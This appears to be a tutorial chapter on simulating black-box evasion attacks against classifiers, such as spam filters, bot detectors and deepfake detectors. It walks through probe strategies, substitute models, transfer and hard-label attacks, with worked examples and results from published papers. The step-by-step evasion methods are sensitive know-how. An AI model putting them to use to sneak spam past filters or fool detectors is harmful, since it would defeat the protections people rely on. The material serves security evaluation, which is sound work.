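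The evaluator can find entries like these by loosening the list one line at a time and rerunning the attack. With both words fixed, the spam never evades the filter. It gets through after three changes if the spammer can also alter "winner", and after two if the spammer can alter "free" instead. The security claim holds only if both entries are correct, so these are the entries to check against real spam and the real preprocessing code. The entry for "regards" matters far less, because if both offer words really are fixed, the spam fails whether or not the spammer can add "regards".

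## Simulating the exploration phase

An evaluator who has the filter's weights can check directly which of the allowed changes get a spam email through. An outside attacker doesn't have the weights, so they have to send probes or practise on another model. To simulate this attacker, the evaluator writes a program that uses the same methods, probing or practising on another model, with only the information the attacker would have.

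### What the evaluator has to fix first

The result depends on what the attacker knows beforehand, what each probe returns, and how many probes the attacker can send. Suya, Hong and Tian (2023), in *SoK*, sort attacks on image classifiers by similar criteria: how detailed the feedback is, whether the attacker can send queries interactively, and how much good data the attacker already has. This helped them find a fairer comparison for one newer published attack. They added a substitute model (the attacker's own imitation of the target) to an older attack that had looked weak, and the improved version's results overturned the newer paper's claims.

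Prior knowledge includes the attacker's own data. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 47 papers on copying image classifiers and grouped this data into four kinds. For a company's spam filter, the four kinds would be email from the same source as the training set, business email from elsewhere, unrelated text such as recipes, and generated messages.

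The feedback from a probe can take several forms.

| Feedback | Example for a spam filter |
| --- | --- |
| Label only (accept or reject) | The test message reaches the inbox or the spam folder |
| Score | An online service reports a 94 per cent chance of spam |
| Explanation | The service also lists the words that counted most |
| Delayed or indirect sign | Days later, somebody clicks the link in the message |

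An attacker learns far more from scores than from labels. Take the five-word filter from the previous section, with weights of +2.0 for "free", +1.5 for "winner", −1.2 for "invoice", −1.0 for "meeting" and −0.4 for "regards", and a bias of −0.5. If the filter returned its score, an empty message would give −0.5 and a message with only "free" would give 1.5. The difference, 2.0, is the weight of "free". With six probes, one empty message and one for each word, the attacker could work out the bias and all five weights.

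If the filter only accepts or rejects, messages containing just "invoice" or just "regards" both pass, as does the empty message, so the attacker can't tell which word helps more. The attacker can find out by adding each word to a message that the filter narrowly rejects. "Winner" alone scores 1.0 and is rejected. Adding "regards" lowers the score to 0.6, which is still rejected, while adding "invoice" lowers it to −0.2, which passes, so the attacker learns that "invoice" is more useful. Probes near the boundary tend to be the most informative because a small change there can change the filter's decision.

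An indirect sign that a message got through is noisy as well as late. Suppose 1 in 100 people clicks the link when a message reaches the inbox. If the filter passes all 300 copies of a test message, there is about a 5 per cent chance that nobody clicks, so the spammer needs hundreds of emails to get one fairly reliable answer. Delay also limits the search. If each answer takes a day, a thousand probes sent one after another take almost three years. The spammer could send ten batches of a hundred, but then no probe could build on the answers to others in its batch. A simulation of this attacker should withhold answers until the batch is complete and include wrong answers at a realistic rate.

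The probe budget is the maximum number of probes an attacker can send, and an attack may need fewer. Oliynyk and colleagues found that papers sometimes confuse the two numbers. Counting probes is also harder when a service explains its answers, because it may run the classifier many times to explain one answer. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks that use such explanations, asks researchers to state whether they count the attacker's requests or every run of the classifier.

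### Seed, explore, exploit

Sethi and Kantardzic (2017), in *Data Driven Exploratory Attacks on Black Box Classifiers in Adversarial Domains*, describe a general procedure for simulating the attacker. Their attacker knows the number, type and range of the features but not the training data, the kind of classifier or its parameters. Each probe returns only accept or reject. The attacker wants many varied attack inputs that the classifier labels legitimate, and these should far outnumber the probes to justify the effort.

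The procedure, Seed-Explore-Exploit, has three phases. In the seed phase, the attacker finds an input that the classifier accepts. One of the attacks also requires an input that the classifier rejects. To find these seeds, the attacker can guess feature values, try random ones, or borrow an example from a similar application. In a shorter companion paper, *'Security Theater'*, Sethi, Kantardzic and Ryu (2018) suggest that a spammer start with legitimate emails from their own inbox. In the explore phase, the attacker uses the probe budget to test inputs derived from the seeds. In the exploit phase, the attacker uses the findings to generate and send a large set of attack inputs.

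Sethi and Kantardzic built two attacks on this plan. The *anchor points* attack suits an attacker with few probes who wants quick results. It starts from one accepted seed and repeats these steps until the budget runs out:

1. Pick at random one of the inputs that the classifier has accepted so far.
2. Add a random amount to each feature, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation R.
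3. Send the result as a probe, and keep it if the classifier accepts it.

The search radius R changes with the attacker's success:

R = R_min + (R_max − R_min) × (number accepted so far ÷ number of the current probe).

Sethi and Kantardzic let R range from 0.1 to 0.5, with every feature scaled to between 0 and 1. If the classifier has accepted 60 of the first 100 probes, R is 0.34 and the attacker searches widely. If it has accepted only 10, R is 0.14 and the attacker stays close to inputs that worked.

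The accepted inputs are the anchor points. To make an attack input, the attacker picks two of them, adds a little noise to each, and takes a random point on the line between the results. The attacker can do this as often as needed without further probes.

The *reverse engineering* attack uses the probes to train a substitute model. It needs one accepted and one rejected seed, and it places its probes close to the boundary:

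1. Pick at random an accepted input x_L and a rejected input x_M, and find their midpoint.
2. Draw a random vector r and remove the part of it that runs along the line between the two inputs. With d = x_L − x_M, this leaves r′ = r − ((r · d) ÷ (d · d)) d.
3. Scale r′ to a random length of at most 0.25, add it to the midpoint, and send the result as a probe.
4. Add the probe to the accepted or the rejected inputs, depending on the answer.

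Suppose a website tells people from bots by mouse speed and click time. It accepts (0.2, 0.2) and rejects (0.8, 0.2), so the midpoint is (0.5, 0.2) and the difference d is (−0.6, 0). If r is (0.3, 0.4), removing the part along d leaves (0, 0.4). Scaling that to a length of 0.1 and adding it to the midpoint gives the probe (0.5, 0.3). The line from an accepted input to a rejected one must cross the boundary, and the midpoint is a reasonable guess at the crossing point. The sideways step spreads the probes along the boundary.

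When the probe budget runs out, the attacker trains a linear classifier on all the probes and the responses to them. The attacker then runs the anchor points search on this substitute, which uses no probes because the substitute is the attacker's own program. Finally, the attacker submits the resulting inputs to the real classifier.

### Results on ten datasets and Google's service

Sethi and Kantardzic tested both attacks on ten public datasets. Seven came from ordinary classification tasks, such as credit decisions and cancer diagnosis, with one class treated as malicious. The other three were security datasets covering spam email (Spambase), network intrusions (KDD99) and mouse movements by people and bots (a CAPTCHA dataset). Each attack had 1,000 probes and produced 2,000 attack inputs, and the researchers averaged the results over 30 runs. Finding the seeds by random guessing took at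 most about 50 further probes on average.

The first target was a linear support vector machine, whose accuracy on ordinary test data ranged from 72 to 100 per cent across the datasets. On average, it accepted 97.7 per cent of the inputs from the anchor points attack and 91.2 per cent of those from the reverse engineering attack. Later tests used four non-linear classifiers as targets but kept the attacker's substitute linear. The table below gives averages for these four, calculated from the paper's figures for each dataset.

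| Target classifier | Anchor points, average accepted | Reverse engineering, average accepted | Lowest result on any dataset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear support vector machine | 97.7% | 91.2% | 71% |
| Nearest neighbours | 97.0% | 92.9% | 78% |
| Support vector machine with a curved boundary | 93.0% | 85.5% | 48% |
| Decision tree | 82.8% | 62.2% | 8% |
| Random forest | 89.5% | 72.6% | 27% |

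The change weakened reverse engineering more, because a straight boundary is a poor approximation of a complicated one. The 8 per cent came from the anchor points attack on a decision tree trained on Spambase. Sethi and Kantardzic explain that this tree relies on a few key features, while the attack spreads its random changes over all 57.

They also uploaded the three security datasets to Google's cloud prediction service, which trained a classifier on each without disclosing its method. The service accepted 99 to 100 per cent of the anchor points inputs and 97 to 100 per cent of the reverse engineering inputs. On Spambase, the substitute classified only 48.1 per cent of the original data correctly, but the service accepted every attack input it produced. An attack can succeed with a substitute that misclassifies most real emails, as long as the substitute correctly identifies some region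 that the target accepts.

These rates measure something weaker than evasion as the previous section defined it, because Sethi and Kantardzic count any input that the classifier labels legitimate as a success, without checking that it does anything malicious. The anchor points attack begins with a legitimate input and never adds an offer or an exploit to it. The random changes can also produce impossible values, and so can taking the point halfway between two inputs, which gives 0.5 for a yes-or-no feature that is 0 in one and 1 in the other.

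The experiments also lack a baseline of purely random inputs. On the cancer dataset, finding seeds took about 43 random probes, but the classifier then accepted 99 per cent of the probes around the accepted seed. This may be because the classifier labels almost the whole feature space legitimate, and the rejected seed was the hard one to find. If so, random inputs would do nearly as well as the attack.

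An evaluator can keep the procedure and solve both problems by starting the attack from a real malicious input and, after every random change, resetting the fixed features, rounding the yes-or-no features and recomputing the linked ones. The evaluator can then measure how much the probing contributed by comparing the attack with a baseline of the same number of random inputs that obey the same rules.

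### Why the attack inputs should vary

An attacker who finds one input that works could send it two thousand times, but the defender could stop the whole campaign with a blocklist, a list of known attack inputs that the system refuses. Many blocklists also catch near copies. Sethi and Kantardzic therefore measured the spread of the successful inputs using their standard deviation, the average distance from each input to its five nearest neighbours, and the average length of the links in the shortest network that connects them all. The last measure detects tight clusters that lie far apart.

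Reverse engineering scored higher than anchor points on all three measures for every dataset. Against the linear classifier on KDD99, for example, its average link was 1.53 long, compared with 0.91 for anchor points.

They then simulated a blocklist. The attacker sent 2,000 inputs, the defender listed them all, and the attacker made another 2,000 from the same findings. The blocklist stopped any new input within 0.1 × √d of a listed one, where d is the number of features. It stopped about 45 per cent of the anchor points attacks on average. On eight of the ten datasets it stopped none of the reverse engineering attacks. Increasing the blocking distance would stop more attacks but also block more legitimate inputs.

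Part of the difference between the two attacks comes from the settings. The researchers added noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the reverse engineering inputs and only 0.1 to the anchor points inputs, because the attacker can check the reverse engineering inputs against the substitute classifier before sending them. When they raised the anchor points noise to 0.5 on three datasets, the inputs became more varied but fewer got past the classifier. An evaluator should report the success rate and the variety together, and preferably the number of attacks that get past both the classifier and the blocklist in use.

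### Why evasions found on a substitute work on the target

Transfer is the tendency of evasions to work on models other than the one they were built for. The five-word filter shows how it can happen. Suppose the attacker's substitute has weights of +1.4 for "free" and "winner", −0.9 for "invoice", −1.1 for "meeting" and −0.1 for "regards", with a bias of −0.4. Every number differs from the target's, but the signs match. The spam contains "free" and "winner", and the attacker must keep "free".

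Deleting "winner" and adding "meeting" lowers the spam's score on the substitute from 2.4 to −0.1, so it passes. The same email scores 0.5 on the target and is blocked. If the attacker also adds "invoice", the email scores −1.0 on the substitute and −0.7 on the target, so it passes both. The attacker can evade the target without knowing its exact weights if the changes lower the score on both models and push the substitute's score far enough below the threshold to cover the difference between them.

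Larger models trained for the same task often share weaknesses too. In *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) argue that networks trained well on the same data learn similar internal representations even when their parameters differ. This explanation is plausible, but their formal statement of it is closer to an assumption than a proof.

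Two papers established the approach. Tramèr and colleagues, in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), showed that customers of commercial prediction services could copy the underlying models by sending queries, an attack now called model extraction or model stealing. Papernot and colleagues applied the idea to evasion in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2017). They trained a substitute model using only the labels the target returned, used their full knowledge of the substitute to build evasive inputs, and sent these to the target.

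Researchers measure a substitute in three ways. Accuracy is the share of test inputs that it labels correctly. Fidelity is the share on which it agrees with the target, whether or not the target is right. Transferability is the share of inputs fooling the substitute that also fool the target. Transferability matters most to an evader, but it is the hardest to compare between papers. Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed 12 papers that report it and found that the largest change allowed to a pixel ranged from 0.01 to 0.9.

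Measurements of fidelity show how much it depends on the attacker's data. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, copied classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. Each probe returned only a label. The table gives the fidelity of one type of substitute to their most accurate target, which labelled 97 per cent of test pictures correctly.

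| Pictures the attacker sends | 1,000 probes | 10,000 probes | 45,000 probes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From CIFAR-10 itself | 82.7% | 92.3% | 95.4% |
| From CINIC-10, a similar collection | 73.4% | 86.4% | 91.8% |
| Made by an image generator | 67.1% | 70.6% | 74.0% |

With 5,000 similar pictures, the attacker reached 84.1 per cent, slightly more than with 1,000 pictures from the target's own collection. All these substitutes started from a network already trained on ImageNet, a large public image collection. A smaller network without this pretraining reached only 48.2 per cent with 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. The two networks also differ in design, so the gap can't be attributed to pretraining alone.

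The substitutes copied the targets' correct answers much better than their mistakes. With 45,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and the same network design as the target, a substitute reproduced 98 per cent of the best target's correct answers but only 51 per cent of its wrong ones. High fidelity is therefore weak evidence that an attacker can predict the target's errors, which an evader needs to find. The errors in this test were ordinary mistakes on unaltered pictures, so the test doesn't establish how well deliberate evasions transfer.

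### Attackers who send no probes

The attacker may not need the target's outputs if public data or models are close enough to the target's own. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) defines its transfer attacks as those in which the attacker has full access to one or more substitute models and sends the target no queries while building the attack.

Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, measured how well such attacks work. They trained 60 detectors of faked face images, one for each combination of six network designs, two kinds of pretraining (training on another task beforehand) and five sets of fakes. For each detector, they altered 2,000 fake images to fool it, changing no pixel value by more than 8 on a scale of 255, and tested the altered images on all the other detectors.

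They used two attack methods, AutoAttack and CW-EOT. AutoAttack is a standard collection of attacks on image classifiers. CW-EOT looks for changes that fool the substitute by a margin and still work when the image is slightly rotated, shifted or has noise added. Both almost always succeeded against the detector they were built for. Against other detectors, AutoAttack succeeded on average 7.2 per cent of the time and CW-EOT 19.5 per cent.

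The averages don't show the large differences between substitutes. The next table lists how many percentage points a shared property added to the success rate, with the other measured properties held equal.

| Shared by substitute and target | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network design | +22.3 | +13.5 |
| Kind of pretraining | +9.4 | +21.3 |
| Set of fakes used for training | +3.2 | +19.0 |
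| Broad family of designs | +3.7 | +7.1 |

Pretraining matters because developers often start from public networks, which attackers can also download. A defender who keeps the final model secret but builds it on a popular public network still gives attackers a useful substitute for it.

Mamede and colleagues also counted how many fakes got through in at least one of their altered versions. The rate averaged 64.5 per cent, even after they excluded substitutes with the target's network design or its complete set of fakes. This is an upper bound for an attacker without feedback, because it assumes the attacker always picks the right version. Each target has 30 or 40 eligible substitutes, and with two attack methods that makes 60 or 80 versions of each image, so an attacker who can't tell which one will work would have to send them all or guess. All 60 detectors also learned from the same underlying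 collection of videos, so a real outsider's substitutes could be less similar to the target.

A substitute's resistance to attack may be a poor guide to how useful it is to an attacker. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 hardened CIFAR-10 models by how well they resist direct attack and tested one from each tenth of the ranking as a substitute. It found no consistent relation between a model's resistance and how well evasions built on it transferred, though a sample of ten is weak evidence that none exists.

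Jalwana and colleagues tested an attacker who had only public pictures. They collected about two million from Flickr and Google's search engine, trained substitute models on a selection of them, and used these to attack standard ImageNet classifiers. The attacks lowered the targets' accuracy by 20.5 to 61.0 percentage points, depending on the substitutes, without probing the targets. In a further test with two-class substitutes, they let the attacker query the target and train on pictures near its boundary. Even with 10,000 such pictures per class, this improved the attack by only 5.1 per cent. For this kind of target, an evaluation that simulated only probing attackers would miss much of the danger.

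### How the simulation goes wrong

The simulated attacker often gets help that a real one wouldn't. It may see the classifier's scores when the deployed system shows only whether a message arrived. It may also query the classifier with feature vectors, as in the experiments of Sethi and Kantardzic, while a spammer can only send emails. In both cases the simulation underestimates the work a real attacker has to do.

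The evaluator can also help the simulated attacker after the evasions are built. If the evaluator builds evasions on twenty substitutes and reports the one that worked best on the target, that choice used the target's answers. The evaluator should either count those answers against the probe budget or make the simulated attacker choose an evasion before any are tested on the target. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) similarly found that a lenient test with a convenient substitute can overstate how well an attack transfers.

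Evaluators often take the simulated attacker's seeds and practice data from the defender's own collection because they already have it on their computer. This helps the attacker. Jalwana and colleagues list many studies of transfer in which the substitute and target learned from the same data. To measure the effect, they repeated their attack with substitutes that shared the target's training data and its 1,000 classes. The table compares the resulting loss of accuracy, in percentage points, with the loss from substitutes trained on about 25 classes of the collected pictures.

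| Networks used as substitutes | Collected pictures | Target's own data and classes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MobileNet, DenseNet and one ResNet | 53.9 | 57.8 |
| MobileNet, DenseNet and two VGGs | 57.1 | 67.5 |
| MobileNet, DenseNet and two ResNets | 58.1 | 71.9 |

The overlap added between 4 and 14 points. Even the attacker with collected pictures had some inside knowledge, since the researchers had gathered those pictures to match ImageNet's class names.

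A real attacker also can't check a substitute on the defender's test data. In the experiments by Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, an attacker who used 45,000 generated pictures and kept some others for checking would have measured a fidelity of 97.5 per cent, but the fidelity on real CIFAR-10 pictures was 74.0. An attacker with the harder CINIC-10 pictures would have underestimated fidelity, measuring 83.5 per cent when the true figure was 91.8. A simulated attacker whose attack is tuned on the defender's test set never makes these mistakes.

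A simulated attacker can also be too weak. On Spambase, the anchor points attack got 48 per cent of inputs past the support vector machine with a curved boundary, while reverse engineering with the same budget got 84 per cent through. An evaluator who ran only the first attack would underestimate the risk. Likewise, a single badly matched substitute can make a deepfake detector look safe. The evaluator should try several attacks and substitutes within the attacker's means before treating a low success rate as evidence that the classifier is secure.

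An evaluator can avoid accidentally helping the simulated attacker by running it as a separate program with its own data folder. The program can reach the classifier only through a function that takes a real email, returns what the attacker would see, and counts the probe. The evaluator has to add anything else the program needs, such as the list of features or a sample of legitimate email, to the folder by hand, and can record where a real attacker would have got it.

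## Estimating how many probes an attack needs

An evaluator who counts a simulated attacker's probes still has to decide when to stop the attack. Reported counts run from a few hundred probes to over six million. They depend on the classifier, the number of features, how small the change has to be, and whether a rejected probe is worse for the attacker than an accepted one.

### Ten probes along one line

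The simplest estimate comes from binary search. The website from the previous section tells people from bots by mouse speed and click time. With the click time held at 0.2, it accepts a mouse speed of 0.2 and rejects 0.8. Suppose it switches from accepting to rejecting at 0.53, which the attacker doesn't know. The attacker probes the midpoint, 0.5, and the site accepts it, so the switch lies between 0.5 and 0.8. The site rejects the next three midpoints, 0.65, 0.575 and 0.5375. After four probes, the attacker knows the switch lies between 0.5 and 0.5375.

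Every probe halves the interval, so ten probes shrink it to 1/1,024 of its original length. In general, if the two starting inputs are a distance G apart and the attacker wants the boundary to within η, the search takes

⌈log₂(G ÷ η)⌉

probes, where the brackets mean rounding up. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, note that no other method does better in the worst case.

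Repeating the search along 100 features takes about 1,000 probes. Against a linear classifier, this reveals the relative size of every weight. If a rejected input has score s, moving feature i alone reaches the boundary after a distance of s ÷ |wᵢ|, so a feature that reaches it in half the distance has twice the weight. Greater precision adds few probes, since 20 per feature are enough to locate the boundary to a millionth. But the total grows in proportion to the number of features. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, so ten probes for each comes to 30,720.

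The figure of 1,000 holds only if each of the 100 lines crosses the boundary within the feature's valid range, and the line for a feature with a small weight may never do so. The attacker also has to know the features and be able to build an input at any midpoint. On a network, even features that the attacker sets may not reach the classifier as intended, because routers may alter the attacker's packets and change their timing and order, as Barreno and colleagues point out.

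The answers also have to be correct, and the classifier has to stay the same throughout. If 5 per cent of answers are wrong, there is a 40 per cent chance of at least one error in ten probes, and one error sends the search into the wrong half. Sending each probe three times and taking the majority answer cuts that chance to about 7 per cent but raises the number of probes from 10 to 30.

An attacker can use binary search even when each feature is only a word's presence or absence, by searching over a list of word changes. Suppose a spam email and a legitimate one differ in 1,000 words. The attacker lists the 1,000 changes that turn one into the other, probes the email with the first 500 made, and keeps halving the part of the list where the label flips. After ten probes, the attacker has found a single word whose change flips the label.

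### The cheapest evasion of a linear filter

Most attackers have no use for the weights themselves. They want an input that gets through and still does its job. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, turned this into a formal problem. The attacker starts with one accepted input, one rejected input and a cost function a(x), which measures how much worse x serves the attacker than the ideal input would. For a classifier c that returns 0 for accepted inputs, the minimal adversarial cost is

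MAC(c, a) = min { a(x) : c(x) = 0 }.

A family of classifiers is *ACRE learnable* (for "adversarial classifier reverse engineering") under a family of cost functions if some algorithm always finds an accepted input with this minimal cost, using polynomially many probes. It is ACRE k-learnable if the algorithm always finds an accepted input whose cost is at most k times the minimum. "Polynomially many" means that the number of probes grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of features and of the lengths of the descriptions of the classifier and the two starting inputs. With n = 100 features, an algorithm that needs n² probes sends 10,000, while one that needs 2ⁿ sends about 10³⁰.

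Some classifiers can't be searched efficiently. Lowd and Meek give the example of a classifier on yes-or-no features that accepts exactly two inputs. If the attacker starts with the one that is less useful to them, only a lucky guess or an exponential search will find the other.

For linear classifiers with continuous features, they prove that the attacker can get within a factor of 1 + ε of the cheapest evasion, for any ε above zero. The cost here is a weighted sum of the changes, a(x) = Σ aᵢ|xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|, where xᵃ is the ideal input and aᵢ the price of changing feature i. The attack works as follows:

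1. Start from the rejected input and change its features to match the accepted one, one at a time, until the label flips. This takes at most n probes and finds a feature with a nonzero weight.
2. Use binary search on that feature to find an accepted input very close to the boundary, then move the feature by one unit. This gives an input at a known distance from the boundary.
3. From there, search along every other feature to find its weight relative to the first.
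4. Pick the feature with the most weight per unit of cost, and change only that feature in the ideal input until the classifier accepts it.

If a single feature can change as much as needed, the evasion that takes the least effort changes only the feature that makes the most progress toward evasion for a given effort. Data-manipulation constraints usually limit how far features can change, so the attacker may have to push the best feature to its limit and then move on to the next best.

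Yes-or-no features are harder. Lowd and Meek prove that even deciding whether a given word can ever affect the label is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. A word with a tiny weight matters only if some combination of other words brings the score almost exactly to the threshold. Finding that combination amounts to picking numbers from a list that add up to a given total, a well-known hard problem.

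The attacker can still evade the filter with at most twice the minimum number of word changes, provided every change counts equally. The attacker starts from an email the filter accepts and lists how it differs from the ideal spam. The attacker then undoes every unnecessary change, tries to replace any two remaining changes with a single different one, and repeats both steps until neither helps.

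For example, with the five-word filter from the earlier sections, the ideal spam contains "free" and "winner", and the attacker knows that an email with "invoice", "meeting" and "regards" gets through. Turning one email into the other takes five changes.

- Putting "free" back gives a score of −1.1, so the filter still accepts the email and the attacker keeps "free".
- Putting "winner" back as well would give 0.4, and removing "invoice" would give 0.1, so both of those changes have to stay.
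- Removing "meeting" gives −0.1, which passes. Removing "regards" too would give 0.3, which doesn't.

The message still has three changes, with "winner" deleted and "invoice" and "regards" added. The attacker then tries the swaps. The third swap restores "winner", removes "regards" and deletes "free". The resulting message scores −0.2 and passes with two changes, the minimum for this filter. The attacker has sent eight probes by then, and sends five more to confirm that no further step helps.

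The guarantee assumes that every word change is equally undesirable to the attacker, so it doesn't cover a spammer who would rather add "regards" than remove "free". If a word has to stay, the attacker can run the search without trying to remove it, but then has to start from an accepted email that contains it.

### What it took against a real filter

Lowd and Meek tested a faster version of this method on two spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages labelled by their recipients. The filters, a naive Bayes model and a maximum entropy model, are common kinds of linear classifier and used almost 290,000 features. They gave the attacker one of three word lists: 23,000 dictionary words, the 1,000 most common words in the training data, or 1,000 random words. They ran the attack 1,000 times for each combination of filter and word list.

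| Word list | Filter | Words changed, median | Cost relative to the cheapest, median | Probes, median | Probes, maximum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dictionary | Naive Bayes | 23 | 1.14 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| Dictionary | Maximum entropy | 10 | 1.17 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| Common words | Naive Bayes | 34 | 1.11 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| Common words | Maximum entropy | 12 | 1.11 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
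| Random words | Naive Bayes | 31 | 1.12 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
| Random words | Maximum entropy | 12 | 1.16 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

No evasion changed more than 1.5 times the minimum number of words, while the proven limit is 2 times. The naive Bayes filter took more probes because it had fewer large weights, so the attacker had to change more words and then test more changes to see which could be undone.

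Shrinking the word list from 23,000 to 1,000 words cut the median number of probes to about a tenth or less, while the spammer had to change only a few more words. A tighter limit on what the attacker can change may therefore reduce the number of probes needed, even as it increases the number of changes. An evaluator who searches over every feature can overestimate how many probes a real attacker would need.

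In a poster for the paper, Lowd and Meek call the number of probes reasonable and suggest sending them in parallel. At one test email per second, 9,000 probes take two and a half hours, 261,000 take three days, and the worst run would take 75 days. A mail provider might not allow that many. In the paper, they add that their algorithms favour simple analysis over using fewer probes, and that knowledge of the domain can reduce the number significantly.

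The medians exclude the 16.3 per cent of naive Bayes runs and 27.6 per cent of maximum entropy runs in which the attacker never found a single word that flipped the label. The researchers expected that a real attacker could usually fix this by also altering the subject line or by starting from a different pair of emails.

### Evasion without learning the boundary

Lowd and Meek's attack on continuous features estimates all the weights before using any. Nelson and colleagues show that the attacker can skip this step, and that the shortcut works for a wider family of classifiers. They call a classifier *convex-inducing* if its accepted region or its rejected region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. Both regions are convex for a linear classifier. An anomaly detector that accepts everything inside a sphere around normal behaviour also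 qualifies, because its accepted region is convex.

An attacker may need exponentially many probes to learn the whole boundary of a general convex region, but doesn't need that many to find a low-cost evasion. Suppose the rejected region is convex and the cost is again a weighted sum of changes. The inputs that cost at most C form a diamond around the ideal input. With D features, this diamond has 2D corners, each of which changes just one feature. If the classifier rejects every corner, convexity implies that it rejects the whole diamond, so every evasion costs more than C. If it accepts a corner, the attacker has an evasion that costs C. The attacker therefore needs at most 2D probes to learn whether an evasion is possible at cost C, and can run a binary search on C.

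The number of steps depends on how uncertain the attacker is at the start. If the cheapest evasion costs somewhere between C⁺ and C⁻, getting within a factor of 1 + ε takes

L = ⌈log₂( log₂(C⁻ ÷ C⁺) ÷ log₂(1 + ε) )⌉

steps. For a ratio of 1,000 between the two bounds and a target within 1 per cent of the cheapest, L is 10. With 100 features the attack then needs at most 2 × 100 × 10 = 2,000 probes. Against a linear classifier, the two starting inputs can show which way to move each feature, which halves this to 1,000. That is the same count as for the plain binary searches, but now for a near-cheapest evasion with no need to estimate the weights.

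A refined version takes several steps along one direction before it checks the others, which reduces the growth in probes from L × D to about √L × D. This can't be improved much further, because Nelson and colleagues prove that when the rejected region can be any convex shape, every algorithm needs at least D or L probes in the worst case, whichever is larger.

When only the accepted region is convex, the diamond may touch it in the middle of a face, where probes at the corners will miss it. A randomised algorithm handles this case, but the number of probes it needs grows roughly as D⁵, which is on the order of ten billion for 100 features. The attack counts as efficient in theory because that growth is polynomial, but nobody could send that many emails.

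Changing the cost function can make the problem exponential. Suppose the rejected region is convex and the attacker measures cost as ordinary straight-line distance. The inputs within a given cost now form a ball, and a modest number of rejected probes can't rule out that the classifier accepts something near its surface between them. Nelson and colleagues prove that getting within a factor k of the cheapest evasion takes at least

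(k² ÷ (k² − 1))^((D − 2)/2)

probes in the worst case. With 100 features, this comes to about 10³⁷ for an evasion within 10 per cent of the cheapest, 1.3 million for one within twice the cheapest, and 24 for one within four times. Getting within twice the cheapest is also exponential when the cost is the largest change to any single feature, a common measure in image research.

These results can't certify a classifier as safe, because they describe the classifier in the family that is hardest to evade. The bound also barely restricts an attacker who can accept four times the minimal change. The upper bounds need similar care, because Nelson and colleagues assume the attacker can query any point in feature space and get a noise-free answer. They acknowledge that a real attacker has to send legitimate objects such as emails, may know only some of the features, and may see only some of the answers.

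### Label-only attacks on neural networks

A neural network's regions don't have to be convex, so none of these guarantees apply to it. A picture also has thousands of features, too many for a separate search along each. *Decision-based* or *hard-label* attacks, which use only the final label, instead search for one good direction for all the features together.

HopSkipJump, from 2020, is the standard older example. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, describe its steps. The attacker starts with an input that the classifier accepts, however little it resembles the original, and repeats the following:

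1. Run a binary search between the original and the accepted input to find a point x_b on the boundary.
2. Take n small random steps r₁, …, rₙ from x_b and probe each resulting point. Record zᵢ = +1 if the classifier accepts the point and −1 if it rejects it.
3. Average the steps with these signs: δ = (z₁r₁ + … + zₙrₙ) ÷ n. The result points roughly towards the accepted side.
4. Move from x_b along δ, starting with a large step and halving it until the classifier accepts the new point. Then return to the binary search.

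On the bot detector, suppose the attacker tries four steps from the boundary. The site rejects (0.03, 0.01) and (0.01, −0.03) and accepts (−0.02, 0.03) and (−0.03, −0.02). The signed average is (−0.0225, 0.0075), which mainly lowers the mouse speed. The boundary, at 0.53, depends on mouse speed alone, so the small increase in click time is an error, which more probes would shrink.

RayS, also from 2020, considers only changes that move every pixel by the same amount, some up and some down, instead of estimating a slope. The attacker flips the sign for a whole block of pixels, uses one probe to check whether that brings the boundary closer, and runs a binary search only if it does. The attacker then repeats this with smaller blocks. The restriction weakens the attack only slightly when the limit is on the largest change to any pixel, since strong attacks with full access to the model often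 produce changes of this form anyway.

Debenedetti and colleagues ran five such attacks on a standard ImageNet classifier. The next table gives the median number of probes each attack took to bring the median change down to a set size. ImageNet has no malicious class, so "rejected" here means the picture still received the label the attacker wanted to escape.

| Attack | Limit on the change | Total probes | Rejected probes |
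| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OPT | Straight-line distance of 10 | 9,731 | 4,975 |
| Boundary Attack | Straight-line distance of 10 | 4,555 | 3,843 |
| Sign-OPT | Straight-line distance of 10 | 2,873 | 1,528 |
| HopSkipJump | Straight-line distance of 10 | 1,752 | 953 |
| HopSkipJump | 8/255 for any pixel | 3,591 | 1,789 |
| RayS | 8/255 for any pixel | 328 | 244 |

The Boundary Attack, from 2017, was the first of its kind, and its original version took over 100,000 probes to find small changes reliably. Much of the gap between that number and the 4,555 in the table is probably due to how small the change has to be, so a probe count is of little use for judging an attack unless the size of the change is also given.

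Recent work concentrates on the start of the attack. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, argue that older attacks waste probes by starting from random noise or a uniform change when the budget is below, say, 100. They choose the first direction from the frequency patterns in the picture, which uses no probes. They then flip signs in blocks that follow those patterns, because a block that cuts across them mixes helpful flips with harmful ones. They report higher success rates than earlier label-only attacks, especially at low budgets, on both standard classifiers and commercial services.

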